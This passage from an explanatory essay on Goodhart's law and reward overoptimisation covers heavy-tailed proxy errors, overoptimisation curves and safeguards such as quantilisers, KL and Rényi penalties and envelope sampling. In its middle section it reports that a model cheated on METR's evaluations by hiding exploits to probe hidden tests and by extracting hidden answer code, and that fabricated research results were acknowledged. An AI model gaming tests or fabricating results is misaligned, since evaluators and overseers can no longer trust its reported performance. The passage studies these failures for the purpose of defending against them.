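where G is the goal and ξ is the error, which they usually assume is independent of G.

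A simple example shows why rare errors matter. Suppose there are a million options, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score equals the true value for all but 100 options, chosen at random, and is 10 points too high for those 100.

| Options selected | How many have the error | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Top 1% by score | 100 of 10,000 | 0.99 |
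| Top 0.1% | 100 of 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Top 0.01% | 100 of 100 | 0.50 |

Moderate selection works very well, but the strictest selection does no better than picking at random. The overall correlation between score and true value, 0.94, does not reveal this. Testing may also miss it. A designer who checks 1,000 options at random has a 90% chance of finding no errors, but an agent that takes the 100 highest-scoring options gets only errors.

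The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, an error ten times the typical size practically never happens. In a power-law distribution, which has a heavy tail, such errors are rare but do occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compare several combinations:

| Goal | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, but its correlation with the measure among the selected options slowly falls to zero |
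| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law with a heavier tail than the error | Power law | The measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal |

The failure is *weak* if further optimisation is useless for the goal and *strong* if it is harmful. Which one occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution. With a thin tail, the error alone is very unlikely to produce an extreme score, so an option with such a score usually has a high true value as well. With a heavy tail, the error can produce an extreme score by itself, so the score is strong evidence of a large error but almost no evidence about the true value.

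El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective we can safely be when a measure's errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever she has already seen. They draw 100,000 versions of the system, which differ in how far they adjust each recommendation after her feedback. The measure underestimates how much past recommendations shift her tastes, but its correlation with the goal is still 0.8. The version with the highest measured value has a true value of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

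Outcomes can be worse if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail for worse options. As the agent selects more strictly, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

A lighter tail is also not always safer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which large errors mostly occur when the goal is low. Strict selection drives the goal towards its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. A designer therefore needs to know where the large errors occur as well as how common they are. In the lemonade example, they all occur at high values of z, which is where the agent looks.

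### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how these errors affect language models trained with reward models. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to compare pairs of answers to written prompts. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to the gold model's preferences. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

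They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores serve as the reward for training the language model itself. The researchers measured how far each method moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

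Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Under both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.05, the best-of-n formula is the lemonade formula with d in place of z.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this 60-fold increase in n raised the divergence only from about 6 to 10. They report that their formulas predicted the gold scores accurately.

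Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, although proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model larger didn't make overoptimisation worse. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues argue that simple noise can't explain the shape of the curves. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, but more slowly. Since it fell, either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart failure also occurred.

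The experiment measured disagreement between two reward models, not between a reward model and people, and it used language models from the GPT-3 series. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear formula for its effect on overoptimisation. The paper also cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

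More recent training often uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A rubric resembles Lancaster's list of characteristics, since an answer earns its reward by meeting the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a training run on medical questions in which the proxy and gold scores rose together at first. At around step 240, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. After 360 more steps, the gold score was still below its peak. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The damage was largest on out-of-distribution questions.

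Not every imperfect proxy produces this curve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes initial improvement followed by decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions. So a designer can't assume that early improvement will continue, or that an early decline means the proxy is useless.

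### New combinations and badly specified scores

An agent's score can fail because nobody has judged the kind of option the agent found, or because the score leaves out something that people have already judged. To tell these apart, we can ask whether people would need to form a new judgment to recognise the problem. If they wouldn't, the score is badly specified.

Recent evidence of cheating by AI models mostly shows badly specified scores. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in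 any other public model it had tested with the same software.

In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
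|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. The trade publication Research & Development World reports that OpenAI, in its documentation for GPT-5.6, acknowledges cases of cheating and of fabricated research results.

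No one needs a new judgment to know that stealing the answer doesn't count as solving the task, and the rules already forbade it. But a program that only checks answers gives a stolen answer the same mark as an honest one. This might not have mattered with weaker models, because a model that couldn't find the hidden code could pass the tests only by solving the task. A more capable model can pass without solving it, just as smiles and clicks stopped occurring together in the customer service example.

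The same can happen when optimising a prompt. *Optimizing the Score* cites an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which changing a prompt raised the measured match between a system's explanations and the desired ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The gain came from copying the vocabulary of the desired explanations, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Comparing the two measures would reveal the problem.

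Even a small mistake in specifying a score can be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for agents that get a slight reward for reaching an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards what people want. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching its final goal but then needs 1,000 steps to get back to where it can try again, so it averages less than 0.1 points per step. If the mistaken score also gives 5 points for every step at the instrumental goal, the agent can score more by staying there and never finishing the task. This can happen even if every state is familiar.

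The hospital example is only partly a failure of extension. No one had tried ten nurses in surgery and none in aftercare, but the managers could have said in advance that patients need aftercare. The lemonade example is closer to a pure failure of extension. It involves a new amount of a known characteristic, and someone who has tasted only weakly sweetened lemonade may not know when more sugar stops improving it.

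The curves for reward models are harder to classify, because a gap between proxy and gold scores doesn't show what caused it. Training may have produced answers with combinations of characteristics that were missing from the comparisons, or the reward model may have left out a characteristic that was present all along. Researchers could test this by collecting new judgments of answers from late in training and refitting the same kind of reward model. If the new version ranks other late answers correctly, the old one lacked examples. If it still fails with plenty of data, it is probably leaving out something people care about.

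### When an imperfect proxy still helps

Some errors don't change what an agent chooses, because only the order of the scores matters. For example, a proxy that adds the same constant to the true value of every option still ranks the options perfectly. *Optimizing the Score* points out that best-of-n sampling with such a proxy can't make the true reward decline systematically as n grows.

Errors that change the ranking can also be harmless on average. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

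(a + c)m / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them. They prove that if a is greater than b, the goal keeps rising with m, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected options falls to zero. They call this the *benign* Goodhart's law. For example, with a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the proxy brings about 0.8 points of true value, however strict the selection. The numerator a + c is the covariance between goal and proxy, so in the normal case further selection helps as long as the two are positively correlated over all the options. The result depends on the normal distribution continuing to hold for the most extreme options, which are the ones people are least likely to have checked.

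Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion about training language models on human feedback. In his model, training makes outputs with higher learned rewards more likely. This improves average quality if the objective is stable and the learned reward matches true quality, but if the learned reward doesn't match true quality, training can amplify the error.

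An agent may also have too little power to reach the harmful options, so a flawed score that can make a strong agent harmful can still make a weak one useful. If the kitchen has only ten spoonfuls of sugar, the agent that maximises sweetness makes the best possible jug of lemonade. Even with 17 spoonfuls, it makes a better jug than any that people have tasted, because the true value stays above 1.8, the value of two spoonfuls, until the jug contains 18.

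Omitted characteristics do no damage if they can't change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, and the proxy equals true utility for states with those levels, then any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in utility. If the hospital fixes the number of nurses in aftercare at three, the agent can move at most seven into surgery, and it stops at a true value of 4.38. This restriction works only if the robot can avoid affecting attributes that nobody has told it about.

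A proxy can help even when the agent is free to sacrifice what the proxy leaves out, if the changes are small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for an agent that doesn't waste resources and a proxy that includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the start and values them correctly while the others stay fixed. Dismissing eight nurses from aftercare to add one to surgery, for example, would waste resources. Suppose the hospital starts with one nurse in surgery and nine in aftercare, for a true value of 4. Another nurse is worth about three times as much in surgery as in aftercare, so maximising a score based only on surgery moves nurses in the right direction at first. The first four moves raise the true value to 4.47, and the next four bring it back to 4. A ninth move leaves no one in aftercare and lowers the true value to 3.16.

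## Limiting how far the extension is trusted

In the last hospital example, the agent would have done best to stop after four moves. It couldn't have worked this out from its score, which rose with every move. Designers therefore need ways to limit how far an agent relies on its score when they don't know where the score is wrong. Dietrich and List's cautious predictor makes no prediction for an unfamiliar context, but an agent has to do something, even if it only stays put or asks for help.

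### Treating the score as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava. A robot that follows it literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in every environment Alice considered, so leaving out the penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

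The reward for a route is a weighted sum w·φ, where φ lists the route's characteristics and w their weights. Alice wrote the weights w̃, and the robot tries to infer the weights w that she meant:

1. It calculates φ̃, the average characteristics of the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in the training environment.
2. It scores those routes under each candidate w. The more a candidate favours them, the more likely it is that Alice would have written w̃ if she meant w. This likelihood is proportional to exp(βw·φ̃), where β is higher the better Alice is at designing rewards.
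3. It divides by Z(w), the total of the same expression over every reward function she could have written. Otherwise, a candidate could win simply by giving every route a high reward.
4. It multiplies by P(w), the candidate's probability before the robot saw Alice's choice.

The result is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(βw·φ̃) / Z(w)

No training route crosses lava, so φ̃ contains no lava, no matter what Alice wrote. The weight on lava therefore drops out of steps 2 and 3, just as the weight on alcohol did at the café. If the robot's initial beliefs treat the weights as independent, it learns nothing about how bad lava is.

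The robot then has to choose a route under this uncertainty. Suppose it loses 1 point for every move. The direct route takes five moves and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes eight moves. The robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 points.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
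| Direct | −15 | −5 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average is the same as using the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. They instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

The worst case depends on what counts as zero. If we measure each route by how much better it is than the direct one, the direct route always scores 0 and the detour scores 7, −3 or −13, so the worst-case rule picks the direct route through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several choices of zero point. With the starting position as zero, the robot stays where it is when it is very unsure. The average characteristics of the training routes worked best in their tests, perhaps because the test maps were similar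 to the training maps.

In tests on simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the squares, robots using the method ran into lava less often than robots that followed the reward literally. In one version, two sensors had always agreed in training, but one now read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The method can help when familiar characteristics that used to occur together no longer do, as with colour and shape in the mazes, as well as when a new characteristic appears. It was less successful when Alice defined her reward using the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

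The robot can be uncertain only about the candidates it considers. If every candidate adds up the values of music and cycling, for example, the robot will be confident that the combination is good. It will be cautious only if some of its candidates include an interaction between the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the candidates must include a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

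Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good things it doesn't recognise, "like a giant pot of gold". If the unfamiliar square in the example is worth 10 points, taking the detour leaves the robot 13 points worse off. A household that followed the same rule might have kept its oil lamps when electric light arrived. The loss can continue indefinitely, because an agent that always avoids something gets no chance to find out what it is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

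### Choosing from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that uses a base distribution and doesn't need a list of candidate rewards. The base distribution gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, for example how likely a person is to take it. The agent, called a *q-quantiliser*, ranks actions by their scores and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1, it imitates ordinary behaviour. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions in the base distribution.

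A quantiliser can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If an action can have hidden costs but no hidden benefits, this gives a bound:

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing Taylor's work, explains that choosing from the top 10% of actions can multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. This holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

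We can apply this to the million options in the last section, where 100 had scores 10 points too high. Suppose each of those 100 also does 100 points of harm that the score leaves out, and the base distribution makes all million options equally likely.

| Agent | Chance of a harmful option | Average value before harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
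| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.50 | 100 | −99.5 |

The quantiliser with q = 0.1 does best, while the stricter one does worse than picking at random. To choose q well, the designer needs some idea of how common and serious the hidden harms are.

Taylor also proved that quantilisers have the best possible guarantee of this kind. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this result depends on an upper limit on the value that the score leaves out. Without that limit, ordinary behaviour may look harmless on average only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms. A quantiliser might then select the harmful actions, so only exact imitation of ordinary behaviour has a guarantee.

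Carey tested quantilisers in three computer games using recordings of human players. In one, the designer wanted a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned so far that it fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximising agent in all three games. They clearly beat simple imitation in the hopping game but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilisers learned from samples of play and only approximated the ideal version.

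A quantiliser mostly avoids novelty. If the base distribution gives a new combination no probability, the quantiliser will never choose it, however good it is. MIRI warns that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The bound also weakens quickly over a series of choices. An agent that picks from the top tenth ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as in the base distribution.

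### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly use a penalty instead of a cutoff. They start from a reference model and choose the new model to maximise

average proxy score − λ × KL divergence from the reference model

A larger λ keeps the new model closer to the reference. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(U/λ), where U is the answer's proxy score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. An answer the reference model would almost never give therefore needs a very high score to become common.

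The penalty doesn't favor any of the answers that the reference model is equally likely to give. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, which can generate images, points out that the proxy alone then determines which becomes more common. With λ = 1, if one of two equally likely answers scores 2 points higher, it becomes about seven times as likely as the other, even if it is worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail to prevent extreme behaviour when the proxy has heavy-tailed errors. A new model can behave like the reference model almost all the time and occasionally give an answer with an enormous proxy score. These answers raise the average score a great deal but add little to the KL divergence because they are so rare.

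For example, suppose the reference model's answer scores above t with probability exp(−√t), which gives an average score of 2. We create a new model by raising this probability to 100/t, without changing the relative probabilities among the answers on each side of t. The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, another measure of how far the new model has moved from the reference model.

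| t | Answers above t in the new model | Average proxy score | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 104 | 0.94 | 91 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 102 | 0.099 | 982 |
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 102 | 0.010 | 9,972 |

As t rises, the average score stays above 100 while the KL divergence approaches zero. If the huge scores are errors, the new model is no more useful than the reference. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 100 would require a KL divergence of at least 5,000.

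Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value has no upper limit, and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the penalty can make the true value as high as we like. However, a light tail isn't enough without independence. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of true value but occur only among mediocre options. The highest scores then come from mediocre options with large errors, so selecting for high scores doesn't improve the true value.

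The researchers tested whether two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, had heavy-tailed scores. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. If a language model produced the best string they found 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by about 13, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those models, though a better search might find higher scores.

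Even if a model that exploits heavy tails exists, training may not find it. Designers can also prevent the problem by limiting the reward, but this can introduce another error. If a trading agent's reward stops rising above a certain profit and stops falling below a certain loss, the agent has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

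*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Rényi divergences of higher order give more weight to the largest increases, as the last column of the table shows. At infinite order, only the largest increase counts, so limiting the divergence limits how much more likely any answer can become. A quantiliser has the same kind of limit, since it can make an answer at most 1/q times as likely as before.

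Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average proxy score can rise, for a class of heavy-tailed distributions that includes the one in the example. The class excludes power laws, which have even heavier tails. In their experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, and with text designed to exploit a reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold scores in closer agreement than the KL penalty did. But limiting the proxy score doesn't guarantee better answers, and a stricter limit also makes it harder to train the model to give an excellent answer that the reference model rarely gives.

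### Generating several meanings for a concept

A penalty can discourage unusual actions without settling what a goal means in a new situation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People now generally define death as brain death and would have to change the definition again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

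Armstrong's approach is to generate several ways to extend a concept and then choose between them or combine them. For example, a program that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass could classify them by animal or by background. Even an unlabelled picture of a wolf on grass shows that animal and background can vary separately, so the program should consider both rules, which fit the old pictures but classify the new one differently. Franklin and colleagues mention a medical program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them.

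The tests Armstrong described to AXRP used simple images. His company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark like his example of faces with words written across them. When the words and expressions stop matching, a program has to produce one rule for each. He said his team had managed this with fairly standard training methods, but he gave no scores. They had considered CoinRun, the game with the misplaced coin, and expected their methods to work there too. Success with faces and words is weak evidence that a program could find the right candidates for a concept such as happiness.

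Once the program has its candidates, a person can choose between them. Armstrong regards this as a stopgap for current systems. He thinks getting the right candidate onto the list is harder than picking it out, so most of the work is done if an AI is already deciding between making videos of happy people and making people happy.

People may also have no settled view for the AI to discover. Armstrong says that the number of human lives the Mona Lisa is worth is undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out. He suggests the AI could instead look for outcomes acceptable under many different answers, since few people's answers would lead to a world without art or without people.

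One way to do this is to add the logarithms of the candidate rewards. Suppose an AI doesn't know whether it should maximise clicks or smiles in the customer service example. Pestering customers makes all of them click "happy" but only 5% smile, while ordinary service makes half of them click and half of them smile. Pestering scores higher if the AI adds the two rates (1.05 to 1), but ordinary service scores higher if it adds their logarithms (−1.4 to −3.0), because very low rates then count heavily against a plan. If the designers did want clicks, however, they get only half as many.

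Conservative combination doesn't work when the candidate goals are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined two goals that agree until a certain moment, after which one favours a high bank balance and the other a low one. No outcome after that moment is good by both standards. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such reversals unless it has evidence that people's preferences really change in this way. He described the approach as a placeholder.

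### When asking is worth its price

If people do have a view, the agent can ask them instead of always trusting the extension or always refusing novel outcomes. Suppose it is choosing homes for the tenant, and she would prefer a new home to her present one with probability p. Moving gains her G points if she would prefer the new home and loses her L points if she wouldn't. Without asking, the agent can refuse the new home, which misses an expected gain of pG, or accept it, which risks an expected loss of (1 − p)L. It should choose the option with the smaller of these two amounts. A reliable answer lets it avoid losing that amount, so the answer is worth the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L.

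| New home | p | G | L | Best choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar flat in a new colour | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | Accept | 0.05 |
| Large flat near the centre | 0.7 | 6 | 10 | Accept | 3 |
| Houseboat | 0.4 | 6 | 10 | Refuse | 2.4 |
| Basement with radon | 0.01 | 6 | 500 | Refuse | 0.06 |

Suppose each of the four homes comes up once, on separate occasions, and the tenant loses 1 point in time and trouble for each question. The agent should then ask only about the large flat and the houseboat, accept the new colour and refuse the basement, which gains an average of 5.5 points in total. Asking about all four gains 3.6. Refusing everything new gains nothing, which is 5.5 points worse than the best policy but much better than accepting everything, which loses 496 points, almost entirely because of the basement.

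Asking is worth less when the answer is unreliable. If she correctly predicts whether she would like the large flat 80% of the time, asking about it is worth 1.56 points instead of 3. If her answer is no better than a coin toss, asking is worth nothing. Unreliability is a problem when the question is about a transformative experience or a concept on which people have no settled view.

The calculation also relies on the agent's own estimate of p. An agent that assumes the value of music and cycling together is the sum of their separate values has no reason to ask about the combination. Some methods have the agent ask when several reward models disagree, but these methods won't detect a mistake that all the models share.

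### Which options to ask about

Developers often ask experts to label typical outputs, then use the labels to correct an automated judge before training a language model to score well with it. As in the example of the million options, typical outputs may contain almost none of the errors that strong optimisation finds. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose asking experts to label outputs that training might make common.

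*Envelope sampling* starts from every reward function within a certain distance of the judge. For each output, it finds the highest probability that a model trained on any one of these functions could give that output, then selects outputs for labelling in proportion to those probabilities. In practice, developers can first train a model on the uncorrected judge, draw samples from it, and keep the less likely samples more often than the common ones.

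Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that training on the corrected judge instead of the true reward lowers the objective (true reward minus the KL penalty) by at most CV/(2λ). V is the variance of the judge's remaining error on the outputs selected for labelling. C is the largest possible ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability of being selected, and it plays a role like 1/q for a quantiliser. Envelope sampling minimises the worst-case value of C.

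They also analyse a simple model in which the judge overrates a set of rare, bad outputs, and each label corrects only the output it describes. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, which together make up 0.1% of typical outputs. By their formulas, even 71,000 labels of typical outputs would have a 95% chance of leaving enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. About 1,500 labels chosen by envelope sampling would have a 95% chance of correcting all 100. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), envelope sampling reduced reward hacking, but labelling typical outputs did not.

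The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge, and the researchers say developers usually can't verify this. It also suits some tasks better than others. A doctor can read a bad clinical note before anyone uses it, so generating the note does no harm. But people have to judge a plan that would change a city from a description or simulation, which may leave out the characteristic that makes the plan bad.
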